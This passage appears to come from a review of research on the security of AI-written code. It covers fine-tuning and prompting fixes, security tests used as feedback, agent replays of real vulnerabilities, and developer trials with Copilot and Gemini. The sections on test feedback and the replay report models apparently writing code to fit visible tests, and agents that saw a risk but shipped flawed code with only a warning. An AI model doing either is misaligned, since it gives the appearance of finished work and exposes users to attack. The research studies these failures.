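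How much any of this matters for deployed software depends on which flaws disappear. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared retraining with three ways of wording the request, using five models and four programming languages. Retraining left about 80% fewer weaknesses than the best wording. Every method removed SQL injection completely, while missing input validation was much harder to remove, and some fixes introduced new validation flaws. (CodeQL was the judge, so the results don't rule out the kind of deletion that Dai and colleagues found.)

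Human reviewers have the same strengths and weaknesses as these methods. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers caught most of the SQL injections but missed most of the flaws caused by missing validation of negative numbers. If this pattern holds generally, these methods work best on the flaws that reviewers were already most likely to catch, and deployed software will improve less than the benchmark gains suggest.

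### Security instructions and repeated prompting

The easiest method is to ask for secure code, but the effect varies from model to model. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, added a general security reminder to nine CWEval tasks. One Qwen model's joint score rose from 28.9% to 44.4%, while another's fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. Reminders can also make code less likely to work. Wang and colleagues found that security instructions lowered the performance of OpenAI's o3 model on ordinary programming tasks by 6.2%.

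More specific instructions work better. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, had five assistants build a small website with registration and login pages, much like the login example. One request didn't mention security, another only added the word "secure", and a third included NIST's password and session guidelines. Finally, the researchers tried repeated prompting, in which they gave the assistant its own code and the NIST guidelines, told it to list which guidelines the code met, partly met or missed, and had it fill the gaps.

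The first two requests consistently produced code that lacked important protections, such as a limit on password guesses. Adding the NIST guidelines helped considerably, and the repeated check gave the most complete protection. Singh and colleagues scored the websites largely against those same guidelines, so the result shows that assistants can follow a list they are given. A developer who doesn't know the list exists gets little from this method.

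Models may already know most of the secure-coding rules listed in a reminder. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions about such rules, and the models they tested scored far above chance. Models with higher scores also tended to write more secure code. But models that could identify the right rule often failed to apply it, or applied it in the wrong place, so they may need something other than a reminder of the rules.

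### Security tests as feedback

Another approach is to attack the code and return the results to the model. A successful attack is direct evidence of a flaw. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) observes that most methods rely on indirect signals, such as a scanner's warning or another model's opinion.

Liang and colleagues divided such tests into two sets for 2,705 runs on 31 Python tasks. Models could be shown the first set, while the second, which had different kinds of attack, stayed hidden and was used only for the final score. Showing a model the first set before it wrote any code raised the joint score by an average of 19.3 points. The score rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two, including a drop from 89.1% to 81.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one benchmark.

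For the other use, the model wrote a program from the description alone and then had up to two chances to revise it if it failed a test. The researchers tried each version of the feedback on the same first drafts, so differences in the drafts could not explain the results. Of 465 drafts, 252 failed a visible test and went back to the model. The way the researchers presented the failures made little difference. With short, organised feedback, 80 programs that had failed the hidden tests now passed them, and none that had passed now failed. With the raw error logs, 83 improved and three got worse.

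Feedback can only correct faults that the tests reveal. Of the programs that passed all the visible tests after organised feedback, 14% failed a hidden one. The rate was 19% when models had seen the tests from the start and 6% when they had seen none, so some models may have been writing code to fit the tests. In one set of 55 runs, every draft passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The repairs are stronger evidence that feedback helps, because each one changed a particular draft from failing to passing.

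Someone also has to supply the tests, which is hard for a new feature. Liang and colleagues took their tests from benchmarks or built their own, which they checked against secure and deliberately vulnerable versions of each program.

### Replaying 70 real vulnerabilities

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) compared several of these methods on mistakes that coding agents had made in real projects. They audited 200 deployed applications and, from the flaws they could reproduce, randomly sampled 70 that covered seven causes, with 4 to 22 flaws per cause. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, either by going back to the previous version or by removing only the flawed code. They then asked a coding agent to build the same feature and checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one came back.

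The baseline combined a standard harness, OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. Two changed the model, one to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna and the other to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. One hardened the harness with a security skill, a reusable set of instructions and checks for the agent. The other four changed the request without naming the flaw or the missing protection. Three repeats of each combination gave 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

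The flaw came back in 434 runs, or 25.8%. The last three columns of the table divide the flaws by cause. In "lost track" cases, the original agent had failed to carry an earlier security requirement through the project. In "shortcut" cases, it had put a working demonstration or a quick fix ahead of security. In "not recognised" cases, usually nobody had stated the requirement.

| Configuration | Runs with flaw (of 210) | Rate | Lost track | Shortcut | Not recognised |
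|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% | 19.6% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Hardened harness | 25 | 11.9% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 83 | 39.5% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 55 | 26.2% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 25.6% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 7.8% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
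| Request adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% | 17.6% | 31.9% | 21.1% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% | 39.2% | 55.1% | 42.2% |

Moving from Luna to Terra cut the number of flawed runs by 29, and moving from Terra to Sol made no difference. With Terra, asking for production-ready code cut the number by 31, while the detailed technical request added 42. Terra's rate of flawed runs ranged from 11.0% to 45.7% depending only on the wording, a much wider range than the one between the weakest and strongest models. Terra with the detailed request did worse than Luna with the short one, so a team that upgraded from Luna to Terra and began writing detailed specifications at the same time could end up with more flaws than before.

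The detailed request probably did harm because the agent followed it too literally. Deng and colleagues read the run records and concluded that precise technical instructions left the agent less room for its own security judgement. But the researchers wrote the detailed requests themselves and kept the missing protection out of them, and an experienced developer's specification might well include it. The existing code in a project may steer agents in a similar way. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares identical tasks in projects where similar code is more secure or less secure, and concludes that agents carry existing vulnerabilities into new code.

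Asking for code that is "ready for production" seems to make particular mistakes less likely without making an application secure. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, even the most basic request ended with "Make it production-ready", and the assistants still left out important protections. This is compatible with the phrase's success in the study by Deng and colleagues, who looked for one flaw per run, while Singh and colleagues checked a long list of protections.

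Terra and Sol are both versions of GPT-5.6, so the comparison between them covers only one generation. A newer generation may bring a bigger improvement than a larger model of the same generation. In the SusVibes tests, about 30% of the working code from GPT-5.6 Sol was secure, compared with 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Deng and colleagues also didn't test Sol with the detailed request, so they can't say whether it would have hurt Sol as much as it hurt Terra.

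Chance affects the smaller differences. Asking for well-structured code prevented six flawed runs out of 210, and asking for a review of changes prevented four. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical runs included both flawed and clean results. The hardened harness and the production-ready request had much larger effects, each preventing more than half of the flawed runs.

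In 90 of the 434 flawed runs (20.7%), the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record but delivered the flawed code anyway. It often left a warning, comment or recommendation instead of adding the protection. Patir and colleagues describe this gap between knowing a rule and applying it. More security knowledge would do little to prevent these failures. Deng and colleagues propose that the harness should block completion until the agent has dealt with any risk it has identified.

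### What live users could change

The replay had no user to read those warnings. A developer who saw a note that the login page didn't yet check passwords might have asked for the check, which would have kept the flaw out of deployment. Someone with no security training might have ignored the note or never opened the file. The replay counts both cases as failures, so it can't show how many of the 90 flaws a user would have stopped.

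Real users also choose their own words, and after the first answer they usually run the application, report errors and ask for changes. Those changes can remove protections that the agent added earlier. The replay measures what happens when researchers add "ready for production" to every request. It can't show how many developers would write that, and the instruction can't prevent many flaws if few of them do.

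Every task had already led an agent to write a vulnerability at least once, so the 25.7% baseline is not a general flaw rate. It also can't show that GPT-5.6 is safer than the agents that wrote the original code, because those agents might not have repeated all 70 mistakes either.

Deng and colleagues scored only whether the target flaw returned. They report no score for whether the new feature worked or whether the agent introduced a different vulnerability, so Dai and colleagues' objection applies here too. In some runs with the hardened harness, the agent may have avoided the flaw by building less of the feature. A user who needed the missing part would have noticed and asked for it, and the flaw could have returned in the agent's next answer.

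## Experiments comparing developers with and without an assistant

To find out how live users affect code security, researchers have asked some developers to write code with an assistant and others to write it without one. Four such experiments reached different results. In one, people with an assistant wrote less secure code. In two, the assistant made no clear difference. In the most recent, nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program. In all four, the researchers read the code themselves to look for flaws. Three of the teams had tried automatic scanners but found them too unreliable on these programs.

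### Short tasks with a security trap

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited 40 students and seven professionals. They randomly assigned 33 participants to work with an assistant running codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI code model, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The assistant was in a separate window, and participants could copy code from it into their answers.

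Of the five short tasks in the table, three were in Python, one (the database task) was in JavaScript and one was in C. Two researchers judged whether each answer worked and whether it was secure.

| Task | Correct | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 67% / 79% | 21% / 43% | 21% / 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 55% / 64% | 3% / 21% | 3% / 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 45% / 36% | 12% / 29% | 6% / 21% |
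| Add a row to a database | 52% / 64% | 36% / 50% | 24% / 43% |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 15% / 21% | 21% / 14% | 0% / 7% |

*Each cell gives the share of people with the assistant, then the share without it. Partly secure answers count as not secure.*

People with the assistant wrote fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. On all five tasks, they wrote fewer answers that were both correct and secure. Their apparent security advantage on the remaining task, in C, came from programs that left out the required commas, printed the number instead of returning it, or didn't work.

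In the signing task, the most common flaw was a weak source of random numbers that came with the library the code used. One participant received code with this flaw from the assistant, noticed from an error message that a line was missing, and added it. The participant then tested that the signing worked and submitted the answer without checking whether the code was secure.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the control group had only 14 people and each accounts for about seven percentage points. The clearest result is for encryption, where about half of those with the assistant gave an outright insecure answer, compared with two of the 14 without it. If the assistant had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). The database result is less certain, because the paper gives two different figures for the control group. Perry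 and colleagues write that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it left an SQL injection vulnerability in their code, a significant difference. But their results table gives 21% for those without it, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Perry and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and adjusted for programming experience, student status and whether people had taken a security course. The assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tasks. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the assistant made answers less secure, but it is not conclusive.

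On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on average than the control group did. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the second figure comes from only two people. Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less tended to give more secure answers. On the folder task, those who gave secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5, and those who gave insecure ones rated it at 4.0.

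About 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with it. People who know more about security may both edit more and write better code, so these results don't prove that editing made the code safer.

### Larger programs in C

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave students a larger task and two weeks to do it. The 58 who submitted code wrote a shopping list as a linked list, a chain of items in which each one stores the memory address of the next. In C, programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Half of the students had an assistant that suggested code in grey text as they typed, much like GitHub Copilot. It ran code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI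 model than the one Perry and colleagues used.

Three researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the code without knowing who had used the assistant. They counted flaws per line and treated a flaw as severe if its type was in MITRE's Top 25.

The assisted students averaged fewer severe flaws per line than the control group. The study's main result is that the assisted students' rate of severe flaws was no more than 10% above the control group's, but the 10% comes from the kind of test the researchers used and is not a measured increase.

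In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two groups are equal and look for evidence of a difference. If a small study finds none, either the groups are equal or the study was too small to show the difference. In a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check side effects, researchers instead assume that the new treatment is worse by more than a chosen margin. Sandoval and colleagues set the margin at 10%. If unassisted students wrote 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, the researchers would assume that assisted students wrote more than 11 unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

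The result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The second group matters more because people are more likely to deploy code that works. The 10% margin is a judgement, as Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge, and a company that runs a payment system might not accept a margin that large.

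The result also depends on counting flaws per line. Assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging about 281 lines compared with 248, which lowers their rate per line. Among functions that passed the tests, they averaged 2.24 severe flaws per function, slightly above the control group's 2.14. They also finished more of the task, writing 124 passing functions with 278 severe flaws in total, while the control group wrote 84 with 180. The assistant therefore hardly changed the number of severe flaws per function, but the assisted group wrote about 50% more working functions, with a roughly proportional increase in severe flaws.

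Sandoval and colleagues then traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to their origin. The students had introduced 63% themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, whether or not the students had modified them. Students had written 60% of the code, so their own code and the suggested code had flaws at about the same rate.

Many students stored only the address of a shopping item's name instead of copying the name into the list, so the list could end up pointing to memory that the program had since reused. In 17 of the 24 assisted programs with this flaw, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student saw the flaw in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them and had four instances in the final program. Other students introduced the flaw themselves, and the assistant then suggested it again elsewhere.

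*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) also used C and gave participants two problems. The easier one was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to write a function that carried out the transactions listed in a file and then renamed the file. The 25 participants, nearly all students and mostly new to Copilot, solved one problem with it and the other without. They had an hour for each and were told to write secure code.

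The researchers looked for 11 types of flaw in the sign-in function and 12 in the transaction function, and scored each solution by the share of types it avoided. They analysed only solutions that worked. On the easier sign-in problem, the median score was 81.82 out of 100 in both groups, so the median solution had two of the 11 types. On the harder transaction problem, the median was 54.17 with Copilot and 41.67 without. The ten working solutions with Copilot had an average of 5.2 types of flaw, and the eight without it had 6.0.

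Asare and colleagues suggest that people under pressure looked for any solution rather than a secure one, while Copilot's suggestions were no less secure than before. That is plausible, but the difference on the harder problem could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), so the experiment is only a reason to test further whether assistants help more with difficult tasks.

### Professionals using security libraries

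The most recent of the four experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), had professional developers and a newer model. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired freelancers with at least a year of Java experience. Of the 49 who completed the work, the researchers excluded five for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task meant to be done without it. Each of the remaining 44 did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without any AI tool. The researchers balanced the order and which task each person did with Copilot, so 22 people did each task with it and the other 22 did it without. They told all participants that they would evaluate the code for both function and security.

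Both tasks used libraries in which the programmer has to switch on some of the security features. In the easier task, participants wrote a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server using JSSE, Java's standard library for such connections. In the harder one, they used Google's version of OAuth, a system that lets an application access someone's account without learning the password. Their program had to get a user's permission and count the unread messages in the user's Gmail inbox.

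Copilot helped people produce working code. Everyone completed the connection task, but those with Copilot took an average of 14 minutes and those without it took 26. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 attempts with Copilot produced a working solution, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes rather than 62. The difference in working solutions remained significant after Mousavi and colleagues adjusted for experience and familiarity with the libraries (p = 0.007).

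None of the programs was fully secure in either condition. In the connection task, all 44 programs lacked hostname verification, which checks that the certificate a server presents belongs to the server the program meant to reach. JSSE checks by default that a trusted authority issued the certificate, but the programmer must add hostname verification separately. Without it, an attacker can intercept the connection and present a valid certificate for a different server.

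Far fewer participants made mistakes where the library was secure by default. Two participants without Copilot and one with it replaced the built-in certificate check with code that accepted any certificate. A third flaw, an outdated or unspecified version of TLS (the protocol that encrypts the connection), appeared in 19 programs without Copilot and 18 with it. With 22 people in each condition, the number with Copilot would have had to be about 12 for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

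The OAuth programs had a similar pattern. None included either the random value that ties Google's reply to the user's session or PKCE, which prevents an attacker from using an intercepted login code. Two people sent data over an unencrypted connection, both working without Copilot.

Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs, but none of them was fully secure. A company that shipped every program working at the end of the session would ship twice as many insecure programs with Copilot. In ordinary work, developers who ran out of time would keep going, so the difference would be smaller. But participants did not spend the time Copilot saved on security, even though they had two hours in total and knew that security counted.

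### What the professionals asked for and believed

Mousavi and colleagues collected all the prompts from chat logs and screen recordings. Only seven of the 44 participants mentioned security, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, only 1% of prompts mentioned security.

The two professionals who deliberately raised security with Copilot had mixed results. One asked it to review a working OAuth program, received advice that included storing credentials securely, and finished without acting on it. The other began by telling Copilot that it was a security expert, but its first answer for the connection task still contained all three flaws. The code accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the participant asked Copilot to double-check the code for security, it restored the proper certificate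 check.

To see whether such a request would have helped the others, Mousavi and colleagues later reopened the 38 chat sessions that still existed and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol, but only 42% of the missing hostname checks. In 45% of the remaining hostname cases, it recommended the check without adding it. For OAuth, it advised protecting passwords and access tokens, but never mentioned the session value or PKCE.

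The researchers sent this request after the participants had left, so the result shows what one more sentence could have achieved, but not what developers would have done with the answer. The participant who ignored the OAuth advice shows that developers may not apply a recommendation to their code.

Most participants thought their insecure programs were secure. After each task, they rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. They agreed in 31 of 44 answers with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. Eight people acknowledged that the program they wrote without Copilot was insecure, compared with three for the program they wrote with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants were clearly overconfident, but this experiment doesn't show that the assistant caused it. Perry and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence was higher with the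 assistant on every task.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Model | Tasks | Measure of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 40 students, 7 professionals | codex-davinci-002 | Five short tasks in three languages | Whether each answer was secure |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | code-cushman-001 | One larger program in C | Severe flaws per line |
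| Asare and colleagues | 23 students, 2 professionals | Copilot, based on Codex | Two problems in C | Share of flaw types avoided |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot on GPT-4o | Two security tasks in Java | Whether each misuse was present |

The formula from the opening section suggests one reason for the disagreement. Before any checking, a developer working alone has a flaw rate of h. With an assistant that writes a share s of the code, the rate is s·m + (1 − s)·h. The difference between the two is

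s·(m − h)

An assistant therefore makes code less secure if the model is worse than the developer at the task, and more secure if it is better. Both m and h vary by task, so experiments can disagree even if none of them is wrong.

In the shopping-list experiment, Sandoval and colleagues also checked five programs that the model had written by itself. These averaged 2.02 severe flaws per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for students working without the model. Because the two rates were so close, mixing code from the two sources could hardly have changed the overall rate much.

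On the short tasks in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, developers often had a better source of code than the model. The people who restricted file access properly either already knew the technique or found it on the web, and participants with an assistant may have searched less. If so, the assistant did harm partly by replacing a safer source of code. For hostname verification, m and h were both about 1, so Copilot could not make matters worse.

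The programming language also matters. The C task was the only one on which Perry and colleagues saw no clear harm, and the two experiments that found little effect also used C. But the assistant often answered that task in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so the lack of clear harm may just mean that people hardly used its code. Sandoval has since written that the results could differ for web applications, where injection and login flaws dominate, and that everyone makes so many mistakes in C that the high error rate can hide a difference between groups.

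Whether an experiment finds a difference can also depend on how it measures security. Mousavi and colleagues found no fully secure program in either condition. By that standard, Asare and colleagues would also have found no difference, because all 38 working solutions in their experiment had at least one flaw. They found signs of a benefit on the harder problem only because they counted the types of flaw in each solution.

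Differences in skill don't obviously explain the results. Perry and colleagues found that people who had taken a security course wrote more secure code (p = 0.049), but the professionals hired by Mousavi and colleagues all produced insecure programs, whatever their background. The professionals had harder material, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

Instructions about security probably affected all participants. Perry and colleagues introduced the tasks as security-related, Asare and colleagues asked for secure code, and Mousavi and colleagues announced that they would evaluate security. A developer with an ordinary request for a login page gets no such reminder. The flaw rates in these experiments may therefore be lower than in everyday work, both with and without an assistant.

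Comparing only the programs that work can bias an experiment's results. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but an assistant can change who finishes. Suppose each group has ten strong programmers, who would complete the task either way, and ten weaker ones, who would complete it only with an assistant. If the weaker programmers write more security flaws, the average working program looks less secure in the assisted group, even if the assistant has made nobody's code worse.

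This bias could have affected the shopping-list experiment, where the assisted students completed many more functions. If so, it would have made the assistant look worse, which makes the lack of a large increase in flaws somewhat more reassuring. It doesn't affect the main OAuth result, because all the working programs were insecure.

Egli and Balebako propose a standard method for such comparisons that scores security only after a program has passed its functional tests. This avoids counting empty functions as secure, but it leaves out participants who didn't finish, and the two groups may finish at different rates. Measuring the share of all participants in each group whose programs are both correct and secure avoids both problems. The last column of the table for Perry and colleagues gives this share, which is lower with the assistant on every task.

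### Newer trials and coding agents

More recent trials have not clearly settled the question either. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), an experiment with 159 developers, found no significant difference in security between code written with Google's Gemini and code written without an AI tool.

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students in a laboratory and 80 freelancers online to write the part of a registration page that stores passwords. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store the passwords securely, or both instructions.

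In the online study, telling participants to store passwords securely significantly improved the results, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect. Participants told to do both scored higher than people who used no AI. This suggests that an assistant can help when the developer has a clear security goal. The goal also mattered in an earlier study with the same task, from before such tools were common. No students in that study stored passwords securely unless the researchers had asked them to.

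The comparison with people who used no AI is weaker evidence than the comparison between instructions. Everyone was free to use AI, and many did so without being told to, so those who used none had chosen not to and may have differed in skill or in how they approached the task. People's tendency to use AI without being told to also makes a true control group harder to maintain, and Mousavi and colleagues had to exclude participants because of it.

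All of these trials tested assistants or chatbots. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned developers to work with or without a coding agent and then compared the security of their code. The closest evidence comes from records of ordinary use. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that vibe-coded changes introduced scanner-detected flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes people and agents wrote together.

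That is a large gap, but the users chose when to let the agent do everything. They may have done so on different kinds of projects, or known less about security than the people who wrote their own code. A trial could separate the effect of the agent from these differences. It would need longer tasks, since an agent can build in minutes what took the students two weeks.

### A different question from whether safer models help

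Comparing developers with and without an assistant can't measure how much of an improvement in the model reaches the finished code. Adding an assistant changes several things, including where the code comes from, how fast people work, how much they write themselves and how often they consult documentation, whereas a safer model might change only the quality of the suggestions.

In the opening example, the model and the developer were equally likely to write a flaw, so an experiment with and without the assistant would show no difference in security. Yet halving the model's flaw rate still removed a quarter of the flaws. The neutral result from the shopping-list experiment therefore does not rule out a substantial benefit from a safer model.

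In that experiment, suggestions accounted for 36% of the flaws in the assisted students' code, so flawless suggestions would have removed roughly that share if the students had written the rest of the code exactly as before. The reduction could have been larger, because students sometimes repeated a pattern from the surrounding code, and a safer model would have given them better patterns to repeat. It could also have been smaller if better suggestions led them to check less.

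A finding that assistants make code less secure is equally hard to apply to safer models. Perry and colleagues found signs that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and trusted it too much. A safer model would leave fewer flaws in the code they copied, but the experiment does not show whether their trust would stay the same or they would become more careless about the remaining flaws.

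Ordering the four experiments by the age of their models to look for a trend would also be misleading. The stronger of the two early OpenAI models was used in the experiment with the worse result, but the two experiments also differed in tasks, languages, participants and scoring. GPT-4o, the newest model in the four experiments, is old by late 2026 standards. Anthropic's latest models did far better on SusVibes than its earlier ones, and if the professionals repeated the OAuth task with one of the newer models, it might add the missing protections without being asked.

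These experiments also end when the participant stops working, so they leave out the code review and automatic scans that can catch flaws before release. Participants work on someone else's problem for a small payment. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) points out that such controlled tests reveal little about how developers think and act in their own ongoing work. A direct test of whether safer models lead to safer software would give every participant an assistant and vary only how secure its suggestions are.

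## Experiments that change the assistant

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers to an original code model or a hardened version of it and then compared their finished code. *SecureVibe* evaluates a recent training method with functional and security tests instead of with users. The same gap exists for security instructions. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that one such instruction cut security findings by about a third across 400 generated web applications, but no live developers took part.

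The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed something else about the assistant. Researchers have compared the free and paid versions of one product, given professionals an assistant that deliberately suggested insecure code, and changed how an assistant displays the same model's suggestions. Developers kept most of the insecure suggestions from one of the tools, and the improved display removed nearly a third of the vulnerabilities. Moving to a generally stronger model had a smaller effect that may be due to chance.

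### Free and paid versions of Gemini

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired freelancers to finish a small web application where people keep a list of links to their websites and social media profiles. The application was written with Flask, a Python web framework. Participants wrote the code for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting links, which took an average of 144 minutes. One group used no AI tool, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the third used the paid version, which ran on a different model with more advanced reasoning.

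The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security, but didn't reveal that they were comparing AI tools. A participant in the pilot study had dropped out on learning that AI wasn't allowed. Two researchers then read the programs and scored the 138 out of 159 that worked, giving each one point for every one of five types of flaw it avoided.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
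|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs (of 53) | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Mean security score (of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Missing input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| No CSRF protection | 96% | 93% | 96% |

*Flaw rates are shares of the working programs.*

The last row concerns cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend, such as one to delete a link. The usual defence is a secret value in each form, which the malicious page cannot know. Only seven of the 138 programs had any protection against CSRF.

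The average working program had 3.2 of the five flaws without AI, 2.9 with free Gemini and 2.7 with paid Gemini. Password storage improved most. Of the 47 people without AI, 19 stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of the 91 who used either version of Gemini. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. SQL injection was also less common with Gemini, since each group had ten cases and the Gemini group was about twice as large, but that difference is less certain because there were so few cases.

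Gemini's benefits were largest for flaws that developers already knew about. In the survey after the task, 19 participants said they had taken measures against SQL injection, but only four mentioned CSRF and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Eight Gemini users said it had helped with hashing, the irreversible scrambling that protects stored passwords. However, an assistant may do little about a protection that comes up in neither the developer's prompts nor the model's responses.

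Two participants' accounts show that the developer and the model can correct each other. One participant was using the wrong syntax for a parameterized query, the standard defence against SQL injection, and Gemini supplied the right one. The other asked for registration and login code and received code that stored passwords in readable form. This participant knew about password storage and checked the code's security at each step, but a less knowledgeable developer could easily have left the flaw in the program.

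The comparison between free and paid Gemini gives the most direct evidence on whether a better model helps, because both groups had an assistant. Paid users left 6% fewer flaws on average. They did better on cross-site scripting and input validation but slightly worse on the other three types. Google didn't sell the paid version as a security-hardened model, and a model trained to avoid these five types of flaw might have produced a larger difference.

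### How much "no significant difference" rules out

Jost and colleagues conclude that the three groups did not differ significantly in security, though the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came close to the threshold. In a regression that adjusts for experience and other differences between participants, the odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as without AI (p = 0.025). This would normally count as significant, but comparing three groups in pairs takes three tests, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.065. A single test for any difference among the three groups gives a p-value of 0.077.

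The corrected figures are the right ones to use because the researchers set out to test for a difference among all three groups, but they don't show that the assistants made no difference. The adjusted chance of avoiding a given flaw was 36% without AI, 42% with free Gemini and 46% with paid Gemini. For the ten-point gain with the paid version, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 14.9 points, which excludes zero and so conflicts with its p-value of 0.06. The regression implies a much wider range, about 1 to 20 points before correction.

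The experiment provides no good evidence that paid and free Gemini differ (p = 0.68) or that they are equal. Judging from the published averages and the spread of scores, the data are compatible with paid users leaving anywhere from 7% more flaws than free users to 20% fewer, and a 20% cut would matter to a company choosing a model.

The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, here a gap of roughly 0.6 points between the best and worst groups. The observed gap was 0.45 points, and excluding programs that didn't work reduced the sample further.

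That exclusion also affects the comparison, because the free group finished the fewest working programs and the paid group the most. If programs that don't work score zero, the averages become 1.6 without AI, 1.6 with free Gemini and 2.1 with paid Gemini, so only the paid version keeps its advantage over no AI. Scoring them zero is harsh, since their developers might soon have fixed them, but it avoids the bias of comparing only working programs.

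Jost and colleagues had already excluded participants who broke the rules. Seven had used AI when told not to, while 14 in the free group and nine in the paid group had used no AI or a different tool. The free group lost about a fifth of its members this way, possibly including those who found free Gemini least useful. The researchers don't state that they assigned people to groups at random, although the groups were similar in age and experience.

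Jost and colleagues emphasise that programming experience improved security significantly and that Gemini cannot replace it, but they report two different sizes for the effect of experience. An increase of one standard deviation, about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 (p = 0.002) in the text and by 1.23 (p = 0.011) in the regression table. Both figures favour experience, but the table's estimate for paid Gemini against no AI is larger than either, at 1.54. Experience passed the significance threshold because the researchers could estimate its effect more precisely, not because the effect was larger.

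The paid version seems to have helped mostly people with no security background. They scored 2.68 on average with paid Gemini and 1.80 without AI, while people with some security background scored 2.00 and 1.81. The groups were small, with only 19 and 20 people in the comparison showing the larger gain, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a better model would most help the developers who are least able to correct its mistakes.

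### Trust and adoption with a stronger model

A better model could lead people to check its code less, which would cancel out some of the benefit. Jost and colleagues found no sign of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, general trust in Gemini averaged 4.85 among free users and 4.76 among paid users, and trust in it to write secure code averaged 4.20 and 4.06, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Free users reported adopting 57% of its suggestions and paid users 56%. Paid users sent a median of 10 prompts, compared with 5 for free users. They may have been asking for more improvements, but the researchers didn't collect the prompts.

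Only two participants said they trusted Gemini more because it was the paid version. That is mildly reassuring about overtrust, but the two versions produced similar results, so users had little reason to trust one more than the other. An obviously better model might change people's habits over months of use, which a task of a few hours cannot show.

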